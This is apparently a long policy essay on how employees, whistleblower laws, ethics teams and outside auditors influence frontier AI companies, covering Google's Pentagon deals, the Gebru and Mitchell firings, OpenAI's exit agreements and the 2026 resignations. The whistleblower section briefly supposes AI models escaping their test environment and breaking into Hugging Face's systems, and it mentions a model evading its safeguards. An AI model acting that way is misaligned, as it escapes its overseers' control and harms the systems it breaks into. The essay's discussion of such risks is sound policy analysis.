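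| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the letter | About 4,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of Alphabet's staff | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| What the military wanted | Analysis of drone footage | Any lawful use of Gemini on classified networks |
| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse | Google signed and defended the deal |

The early signatories of the 2026 letter included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. But layoffs had weakened the staff by making threats to resign less frightening to managers, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that employees once used to organise. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many employees didn't know about the deal because the company had never clearly announced it.

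Refusing had also become riskier for Google. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products. In Gehlbach's model of exit and voice, managers give way when doing so harms them less than losing the people who object. By 2026, giving way to objecting staff looked much more harmful to Google than it had before, and losing them probably looked less harmful.

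Individual efforts fared no better. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* trying for two months to prevent the deal and later leaving. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned in October 2026 over military contracts.

OpenAI's staff had a little more success that year. After employees objected to the company's own Pentagon deal and customers boycotted ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to offer some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, which Google's did not. But OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so unpublished clauses could undo that guarantee.

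### The 2018 Google walkout

The walkout at Google in November 2018 was about sexual harassment, not AI, but it shows what employees can win by acting together. The New York Times had reported that Google paid $90 million to a departing executive accused of sexual misconduct, which he denied. About 20,000 employees walked out, by the organisers' count. They demanded a staff representative on the board and an end to forced arbitration, which made employees settle disputes privately instead of in court.

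A week after the walkout, Google ended forced arbitration for claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in February 2019 it did the same for all disputes with employees. Facebook changed its rule on harassment claims the day after Google's first announcement. Microsoft and Uber had already ended forced arbitration for such claims, so Google might have followed within a year or two without a walkout. But the timing is hard to explain unless the walkout forced Google to act.

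Google changed a practice that was already becoming hard to defend, but it did not put an employee on its board and it kept control over future decisions. This is a much better result for critics of a practice than for critics of the company's power. Employees also did not achieve it alone, since most learned about the payment from a newspaper.

### Safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, are a better test of quieter influence. 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's example with influencing OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but outsiders had also been pushing for such policies, and METR helped develop the idea.

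The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to produce safety frameworks. So most frontier companies would probably have published something even if Anthropic's staff had not done so first. Insiders may have had more effect on the details, such as which test results would require stronger safeguards.

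Those details sometimes affected what a company did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and more filtering of dangerous questions, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Its framework required these measures, which cost the company money and annoyed some users whose harmless questions the filters blocked.

Anthropic dropped its most demanding commitment, the pledge to halt development. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* dates the removal to February 2026 and describes the gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead.

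The pledge to halt was the most important part of the framework for people who object to the whole project, so they lost more from the change than people who want better tests and safeguards. Employees drafted both the original policy and the weaker one, which also shows that insiders don't all push for the same thing.

Laws have made some of this work more durable. In September 2025 California passed a law that required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But it left most of the content to the companies and allowed them to change their frameworks if they published the new version and their reasons. This resembles the problem Waldman described in privacy law, where companies help define what compliance means. Insiders who write a framework, whether strong or weak, may therefore influence legislators and regulators as well as their employer.

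### What closing a team reveals

Companies have also closed ethics and safety teams, which provides a rough test of how much those teams mattered.

| Company | Team | When it closed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency, and Accountability | November 2022 | A new owner cut about half of all staff |
| Microsoft | Ethics and Society | March 2023 | Part of wider layoffs; a separate Office of Responsible AI stayed |
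| Meta | Responsible AI | November 2023 | Most members moved to generative AI work |
| OpenAI | Superalignment | May 2024 | Both leaders had resigned; other members joined other teams |

It is hard to tell how useful a team was from how the company behaved after closing it, because too much else changed at the same time. Twitter lost so many people, including content moderators, that no one can say how much of its later conduct resulted from losing a small ethics team.

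Microsoft's case is more informative because the news site Platformer reported what the team had been doing. Its members had warned that an image generator could harm artists by copying their styles, and their suggestions included blocking the names of living artists. Microsoft launched the tool in its first test countries without adopting those suggestions. Closing the team probably made little difference to that product, because the company had already ignored its advice. The case gives little reason to keep such a team without giving it more authority.

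OpenAI's team is a clear example of decoupling. In 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that much and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to products.

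Meta's reorganisation is harder to judge. Staff who join a product team can find problems earlier, when they are easier to fix, but they also answer to managers whose main goal is to launch the product. In the interviews, these are the managers who most often overrule ethics workers.

Ethics workers know how easily they can lose their jobs. One told Ahlawat and colleagues that such teams' work "really can be wiped out overnight". Some try to build things that will outlast them, such as a fairness measure in the software that a whole company uses to test new features. Engineers may still see the results after the ethics team has gone, although nothing obliges them to act. Published research can also outlast a team. Outsiders can still use the Twitter team's findings on the political slant of the timeline.

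### Whether the job changes the critic

Suppose a policy analyst joins a frontier company believing it should delay its next model, and two years later thinks the release is fine. The analyst may have seen good evidence that the model is safe, but may also have wanted to agree with friends at work or protect the value of company shares. Outsiders who compare a company's staff over time have a further problem. If the company hires and keeps people who agree with it, the overall views of its staff can shift without anyone changing their mind.

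People can also start acting differently before their opinions change. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics workers narrowed their requests because they knew what product teams would reject. Some also came to accept, or had always accepted, that their job was only to supply information. The scientist who had three months before a launch was frustrated when product teams sacrificed ethics for speed, but still thought product managers should make the final decision. Because the researchers interviewed people at one point in time, they can't show whether people held these views before taking the job.

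Working inside a company gives critics information that could change a reasonable person's mind, including test results and records of how people use a model. Some of this information should make them more worried. If evidence were the main reason employees changed their views, those views would sometimes move towards the company's position and sometimes away from it. Movement almost entirely in the company's favour would be suspicious. Another test would be to show the same evidence to outsiders with no stake in the company and see whether they changed their minds too.

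The psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied social pressure at Bennington College, a small women's college in Vermont, in the 1930s. Most students came from conservative families, but the teachers and the most admired older students were liberal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with 15% of third- and fourth-year students. When Newcomb and his colleagues found the former students about 25 years later, most were still fairly liberal, partly because many had chosen husbands and friends who agreed with them.

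The students may also have heard good arguments for liberal policies, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of social pressure. It does show that a view can last long after someone leaves the place where they adopted it. Former employees who still defend a company years after leaving may therefore have been persuaded by something other than its arguments.

**Financial interest.** The most relevant studies come from auditing, in which a company pays accountants to check its figures. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged a company's ambiguous accounts. Some imagined that this company had hired them, and others that a different company had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. No real fee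 depended on their answers, so the result shows that just being on a company's side can affect judgement.

In a later experiment, Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman paid people to give accurate private estimates of a company's value. The estimates still leaned towards the side each person had been assigned to advise, which suggests that people believed their own biased judgements. AI employees may have even more room for this bias than auditors, who have accounting rules to consult, because nobody can look up the chance that a future model will escape human control.

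People are also poor judges of their own bias. In a 2001 survey of trainee doctors at an American hospital programme, 61% said drug companies' promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed other doctors were equally unaffected. So an AI employee's sincere assurance that owning company shares hasn't affected their opinion is weak evidence.

An experiment by the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo is closer to the position of an employee with shares. Before Israel's 2015 election, they gave randomly chosen voters financial assets, such as shares, to trade for several weeks. These voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process, apparently in part because they learned more about the economic risks of conflict. So a financial stake can lead people to notice real arguments they would otherwise have missed, which makes it difficult to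 tell whether the money or the arguments changed their minds. AI employees usually hold far more valuable shares, for much longer, in the one company whose conduct they are judging.

Hiring and resignations can change how worried a company's staff are overall, even if no one changes their mind. At a company with 1,000 employees, 400 might think it is moving too fast. If 100 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who are happy with its pace, the share of worried staff falls from 40% to 30%. A company that recruits heavily for safety jobs could see the opposite, and seem to make its staff more cautious.

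Surveys of people who work on AI can't yet separate these explanations. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which the general public gave transparency, accountability and privacy higher priority than AI practitioners did. Practitioners may have started out with different priorities or acquired them at work. In 2020, researchers at Georgetown University surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies, and only about a quarter felt negatively about working with the Pentagon. That result helps put the protest letters at Google in proportion, but it doesn't show whether anyone's opinion had changed.

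In one study in the review, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that those around them were taking AI ethics more seriously. This is mild evidence against the idea that company work always makes people care less. But attitudes changed across the industry in those years, and people who had left the industry in disgust might not have agreed to a second interview.

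The evidence from frontier companies is mostly anecdotal. Evan Hubinger's public warnings and the July 2026 employee letter show that a company job doesn't stop everyone from worrying about the dangers of AI. It may have more effect on what people think they should do about them. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, although The Next Web points out that he largely agreed with Jacob Coxon, who resigned. Neither case shows what Hubinger or Coxon would have believed if they had never worked at Anthropic.

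A better study would survey applicants to frontier AI companies before they knew whether they had a job, then survey them all again every year, including those who were rejected and those who later left. It would ask specific questions, such as whether a company should delay a model that fails a particular test, and record how much of each person's wealth was in company shares. Comparing new employees with similar applicants who were narrowly rejected would show whether the job itself had changed people's views. It would be harder to separate the effect of money from that of friendship, but researchers could compare colleagues on the same team who held very different amounts of shares. There is no well-known study of this kind, and companies would have to agree to provide their applicant lists.

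For now, people who join have to take precautions without knowing which influence is strongest. The savings and outside friends that 80,000 Hours recommends should help against financial and social pressure. They don't prevent selective hiring, which can leave critics surrounded by people who agree with the company even if their own views never change.

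## Whether employees can object openly

Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whether employees can criticise their AI company in public without being fired therefore depends on their contract, a few whistleblower laws, and how much the company wants to keep them.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. That autumn they and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. They warned about the energy needed for training, the prejudices in text taken from the internet, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding.

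In November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, arguing that Google's diversity work was achieving nothing and that colleagues should stop writing documents for it. On December 2, a manager replied that Google rejected her conditions and was accepting her resignation immediately because parts of her email to the list were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

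Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said she had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Her colleagues answered that reviewers got a day's notice or less for nearly half of Google's papers. Almost 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. Whether she resigned or was fired, Google chose the date, which Gebru had wanted to negotiate. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at Google, but he did not apologise for ending her employment.

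Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

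Both accounts could be true, since a company can have a reasonable security rule and enforce it more eagerly against a critic. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened without knowing how Google treated other employees who moved similar files, which Google hasn't published. Both women found other work in the field, Gebru by founding DAIR and Mitchell by joining Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

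A person who signs a non-disparagement agreement promises not to criticise a current or former employer. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to make this promise for life and to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had studied philosophy before working on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he risked losing nearly $2 million. He said this was about 85% of his family's wealth.

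Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. OpenAI also released former employees from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

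OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but it could still have kept people quiet. Nobody knows how many former employees signed and then said nothing. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms covering risks, set up anonymous reporting channels, and not punish people who went public after those channels had failed. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

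### The February 2026 resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. But he didn't identify a decision that Anthropic should have made differently, so the company had little to answer.

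Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, left the same day and made a much more specific complaint. OpenAI had just started testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, Hitzig wrote that she didn't think advertising was immoral, but she expected the money from it to push OpenAI into weakening its own rules on using what people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. She thought Facebook had done the same. She proposed alternatives, including an independent body with binding power over how the company uses conversations. OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations.

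Hitzig objected to a lawful practice and could explain her objection without revealing confidential documents, so publishing her essay after she left was fairly safe. OpenAI might not have let her publish it while she worked there.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On September 8, 2026, he announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, immediately replied to questions from the Associated Press, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

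Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been there for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any shares vested. Some critics put his time there at about six weeks, which would also have been too short. He still had shares in OpenAI. Sceptics pointed out that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). The timing suggests that he planned the announcement with the newspaper, but it doesn't affect whether his warning was right.

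Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the race to push companies into cutting corners. Because he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule, his case is weak evidence about how it would treat someone who reported a specific fault.

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks took a different risk by agreeing with parts of the warning while still working there. Hubinger gave his own estimate of the chance of extinction. Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reported. He added that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

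These statements were awkward for a company preparing to go public, but there is no public report of Anthropic disciplining Hubinger or Marks. Benton later left for METR.

Senior managers held similar views about the danger, which probably helped. Five days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo. By early October, Anthropic had warned in its share sale filing of what a headline in The Straits Times (2026) called "existential risks to humanity". Coxon and Amodei differed over what to do. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing development did not mean halting training. In the posts that Nolan quotes, neither Hubinger nor Marks demanded that Anthropic stop. Their treatment shows that employees could discuss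 the risk of extinction openly, but not that they could campaign against the company's plans.

Coxon's life changed more, as he went from being little known to being a leading public advocate of regulation within a month. On October 5 he told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). The council had also invited Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent staff to defend their work, so the insiders who came as critics were all former employees.

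The council's speaker, Julie Menin, also encouraged current employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026).

Someone planning a resignation can't count on the same attention. By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, by paddo's count. Sharma's had reached roughly 1 million, although he was a more senior researcher leaving the same company. Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference, because public opinion had turned against data centres during 2026. Support from Anthropic's staff probably mattered too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the AI Safety Newsletter (*AISN #81*) that company chief executives then drew still more attention to the risks by calling for a slowdown.

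### Pacing the Frontier

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that companies would soon automate AI research and that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace this work. Such tools might, for example, let rival companies and countries check that the others had slowed down.

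The statement had 1,134 signatures on July 28, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Its own page showed 1,171 by the next day, and that afternoon *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,200. By September 9 there were over 1,300.

This is weak evidence that companies tolerate dissent, because many of their leaders signed too, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Stan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement. A junior employee risks little by signing something the chief executive has signed, and may even feel some pressure to sign.

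Signatories also did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to didn't want a pause. Some went further in the personal comments published with the statement. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" in which nobody was willing to stop alone. That comment criticized the whole industry rather than a decision by Gao's managers.

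A clearer test came in October 2025, after OpenAI sent legal demands for documents to nonprofits that had criticised it. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that this "doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so. OpenAI closed his team in February 2026 but kept him in a senior job, as its chief futurist. Achiam had worked there for years, so a recent recruit couldn't assume the same treatment.

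### How vesting raises the price of leaving

Vesting is the schedule on which shares promised to an employee become the employee's own. People who leave usually lose whatever hasn't vested.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company promises a new researcher shares worth $2.4 million over four years. The shares vest at $50,000 a month, but the researcher gets nothing until the end of month six, when the first $300,000 vests.

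| Researcher leaves after | Already vested | Given up at the original share price | Given up if the price has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $2,400,000 | $7,200,000 |
| 6 months | $300,000 | $2,100,000 | $6,300,000 |
| 24 months | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $3,600,000 |
| 48 months | $2,400,000 | $0 | $0 |

An employee four months in, roughly where Coxon was, would gain $300,000 by staying two more months, which is a strong reason to put off any doubts. If the share price rises, leaving becomes harder because the unvested shares are worth more. Companies also tend to promise more shares before the first ones have all vested, so many employees never reach the last row.

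These figures overstate the loss, because the researcher would have had to keep working to earn the shares. A fairer estimate subtracts what the next job would pay. If another company paid the same salary and $10,000 a month in shares, leaving after 24 months would cost the researcher $40,000 a month for the next two years, or $960,000. If the original company's shares had tripled in price, leaving would cost $140,000 a month, or $3.36 million.

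Vesting also discourages people from speaking while they stay, since an employee fired for criticising the company would usually lose the same unvested shares. OpenAI's old exit agreement instead discouraged people from speaking after they left, by threatening shares that had already vested. Companies can reduce the pressure on current employees. In December 2025 OpenAI dropped its own six-month wait for new employees, so that they would be less afraid of losing their job before receiving any shares.

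### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of information to certain recipients. None of the main laws on AI gives employees a general right to criticise their employer in public.

| Law | Who is covered | Which disclosures | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53, reported to the state attorney general, a federal authority or responsible people in the company | Contractors, most other employees, smaller harms, disclosures to the press |
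| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act, reported inside the company or to authorities, and in limited cases to the public | Lawful conduct, information covered by legal privilege |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Employees who work on AI; a version attached to a defence bill adds contractors | Breaches of law and "substantial and specific" dangers, reported inside the company or to government | Vague or general fears, disclosures to the press |

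California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, meaning one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also protects them if they report that their company has broken SB 53, for example by ignoring its published safety framework. A policy analyst who helps to run that framework may well be covered. An employment lawyer at the same company probably isn't, though general California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. The largest developers must also give safety staff an anonymous reporting channel and tell them every month what has happened to their report.

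Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, imagine an employee warning the government that OpenAI's models might escape their test environment, before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Breaking into one company's servers would be unlikely to kill 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, so SB 53 would probably protect the employee only if OpenAI was also violating its own framework or another part of the law.

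The European Union (EU) rules cover more people and apply even without a catastrophe. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so skipping that work is a breach even if nobody gets hurt. Workers can go public if they have already reported a breach to the authorities and got no adequate response, or if they reasonably believe the public faces an imminent danger. An employee in San Francisco can send information to the EU AI Office, but would probably struggle to use European law to get an American job back.

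**US federal law.** Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Its main advantage is that it would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep these disputes out of court. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

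New York's labour law already gives similar protection to people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, including former employees and independent contractors. The Straits Times reported that members of the New York City Council also want to pay whistleblowers a portion of the fines recovered from AI companies. If the portion were 20% (an invented figure), a whistleblower would get $2 million from a $10 million fine, which is about as much as Kokotajlo stood to lose. But there would be a fine only if the company had violated a rule.

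The main weakness of whistleblower law for critics is that it offers little protection to people who object to lawful conduct. Hitzig's complaint about advertising concerned a lawful practice, so even the proposed federal act would probably not have protected it. Coxon objected to the whole project, and a court might find his belief that the race could end in extinction too general to count as a specific danger. A test result showing that a particular model could evade its safeguards would make a stronger case. Someone who objects to the industry's political power gets almost no protection from these laws, since lobbying is legal.

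Securities law sometimes gives employees another way to object. US federal law protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Facebook's products were mostly lawful, but Haugen alleged that the company had misled investors about the harm its products caused.

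### Objecting together

A company can dismiss one critic more easily than it can do without several hundred. The most effective threat by employees of a frontier company came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board had fired Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within days. But they were supporting their chief executive, and many had a financial reason to. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

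Critics of management find it harder to gather such numbers. About 4,000 Google employees opposed Project Maven in 2018, but when Google fired about 50 people after the 2024 sit-ins, not many others left. Large groups also have to limit themselves to demands that everyone can accept. More than 1,300 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, partly because its demands on their employers were so modest. Hitzig acted alone, so she could say exactly what she thought OpenAI should do about advertising.

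US labour law protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, even without a union, but it doesn't clearly protect those who protest what a product does to other people. In 2019 Google fired several employees who had opposed its work with the US border agency, saying they had broken data security rules. Federal labour officials took up their case, but Google settled in 2022, so no final ruling decided whether the law protected their protest. The law also doesn't cover managers or independent contractors.

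A union with a contract can offer much more protection. Union contracts in the US usually allow an employer to fire someone only for "just cause", and an outside arbitrator decides whether the cause was good enough. This could protect a critic better than a whistleblower law because it doesn't depend on reporting a breach or a catastrophe, though it wouldn't excuse leaking secrets.

Few people at frontier companies have such a contract. The Alphabet Workers Union accepts both employees and contractors, but Google doesn't bargain with it over most members' jobs. Even a vote to unionise may not secure one. In 2023 a group of YouTube Music contractors in Texas voted 41 to 0 for the union. Google refused to bargain, arguing that their employer was the contracting firm Cognizant. In February 2024, while one of them was speaking to Austin's city council about the dispute, they learned that they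 had lost their jobs. Google said its contract with Cognizant had ended on schedule.

### Whether technical staff are safer

Companies compete hard for AI researchers, so researchers might be able to say things that would get a lawyer or policy analyst fired. Hubinger, Marks and Achiam fit this idea, but Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs even though both are well-known computer scientists.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, in April 2024 and accused him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that managers had been angry about a memo he sent to the board criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

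Scarce skills seem to protect a person's career more than they protect that person's current job. Jan Leike left OpenAI, publicly criticised its safety culture, and joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving. Most lawyers and policy analysts would face more competition for their next job, and a new employer might worry that they would speak out again.

There are fewer cases of policy staff objecting, but some are discouraging. In January 2026 OpenAI fired the executive who led its product policy team, weeks after she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. SB 53 had just come into force but would be unlikely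 to help, because her concerns did not involve a catastrophe as the law defines one.

Meta used a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy. She published a memoir in March 2025 accusing senior managers of misconduct, and Meta got an arbitrator to order her to stop promoting it. Meta called the book false and said it had fired her in 2017 for poor performance and toxic behaviour. She was still able to testify to a Senate committee in April 2025.

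Social scientists have also complained of limits on their research. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher whose doctorate was in the social study of science, left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because he wanted to publish more freely. The economist Tom Cunningham left in 2025. According to WIRED, he told colleagues that the economics team was under growing pressure to act as the company's advocate. OpenAI's chief strategy officer replied in a memo that the company should build solutions to difficult problems as well as publish research about them.

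Contractors have the least protection. In August 2025 GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who rated and improved the answers of Google's AI models, many of them writers, teachers and others with advanced degrees. They had been arguing with GlobalLogic over pay and working conditions, and some said the firm was retaliating. Google said GlobalLogic was responsible for how it treated its workers. The raters could see many of the problems in the models' answers, but SB 53 doesn't cover contractors.

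There is no well-known case of a lawyer at a frontier company objecting in public. Few may have wanted to, but professional confidentiality would also prevent most of them from explaining themselves, even after leaving.

These few cases can't show how often each group suffers for speaking out. Most people who keep quiet leave no record, and reporters are more likely to notice a famous researcher than a contractor. The critics who fared best while still employed were mostly senior technical staff, but Hubinger and Marks also had a chief executive who agreed with much of what they said. A policy analyst who expects to disagree with management should ask before joining whether the company will put in writing its rules on public comment, what happens to vested and unvested shares if they are dismissed, and whether severance pay depends on a promise of silence.

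## What outside bodies achieve and how independent they are

People outside an AI company can criticise it without risking a job there, but they need a way to make it change. Some publish test results that embarrass the company. Others get laws passed, sue, or examine its models for a government.

### The *Gender Shades* audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard set of test photographs and 86% of another, so a program could score well overall and still fail on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. On this set, the highest error rate for any of the programs was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for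 lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The follow-up also included two companies that the first audit hadn't named:

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
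| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos are a rough comparison group. If better methods had simply spread through the industry, their programs should have improved too, yet their error rates were still high. But the first audit didn't cover them, so they may have started out even worse. Gebru also wasn't a complete outsider, since she worked at Microsoft Research when she and Buolamwini published.

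The companies may also have fixed little beyond what the audit measured. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested face-analysis programs on photographs of 80 celebrities. When the programs guessed gender, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft and 0.5 at Amazon, which had improved its program after the follow-up. It was 19.1 points at Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited. But when Microsoft's and Amazon's programs guessed age, the gap was about 29 points. Age is harder to guess than gender, but that alone doesn't explain why the programs did so much worse on darker-skinned women. Four of the six researchers worked at Google, a competitor whose products the study didn't test.

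*Saving Face* also questions whether a company should sell software that guesses gender, however accurate it is. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw this feature. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites later studies that still found similar disparities in face recognition and age estimation.

In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or suspended sales of facial recognition to the police. Charrington discusses these decisions alongside the audits in *How External Auditing is Changing the Facial Recognition Landscape with Deb Raji*. But the companies acted within weeks of George Floyd's murder, amid protests against the police across American cities, so the protests probably pushed them to act urgently on the audits' findings.

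*Gender Shades* had two authors, both with technical training, though a dermatologist decided the skin-type labels. People without computing degrees did more of the later work. Lawyers and organisers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups campaigned for limits on police surveillance, and San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had banned or restricted facial recognition by early 2020.

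Most audits have less effect. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a communication scholar, worked with Raji and Buolamwini to survey 152 people who audit algorithms or do related work. Their paper *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which the Algorithmic Justice League dates to June 2022, reports that 80% of auditors had made recommendations that were not implemented. The figure counts auditors with at least one such recommendation, so an auditor who saw 19 of 20 suggestions adopted would count the same as one who saw none adopted. Some of the rejected suggestions may also have been impractical.

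### The campaign for SB 53

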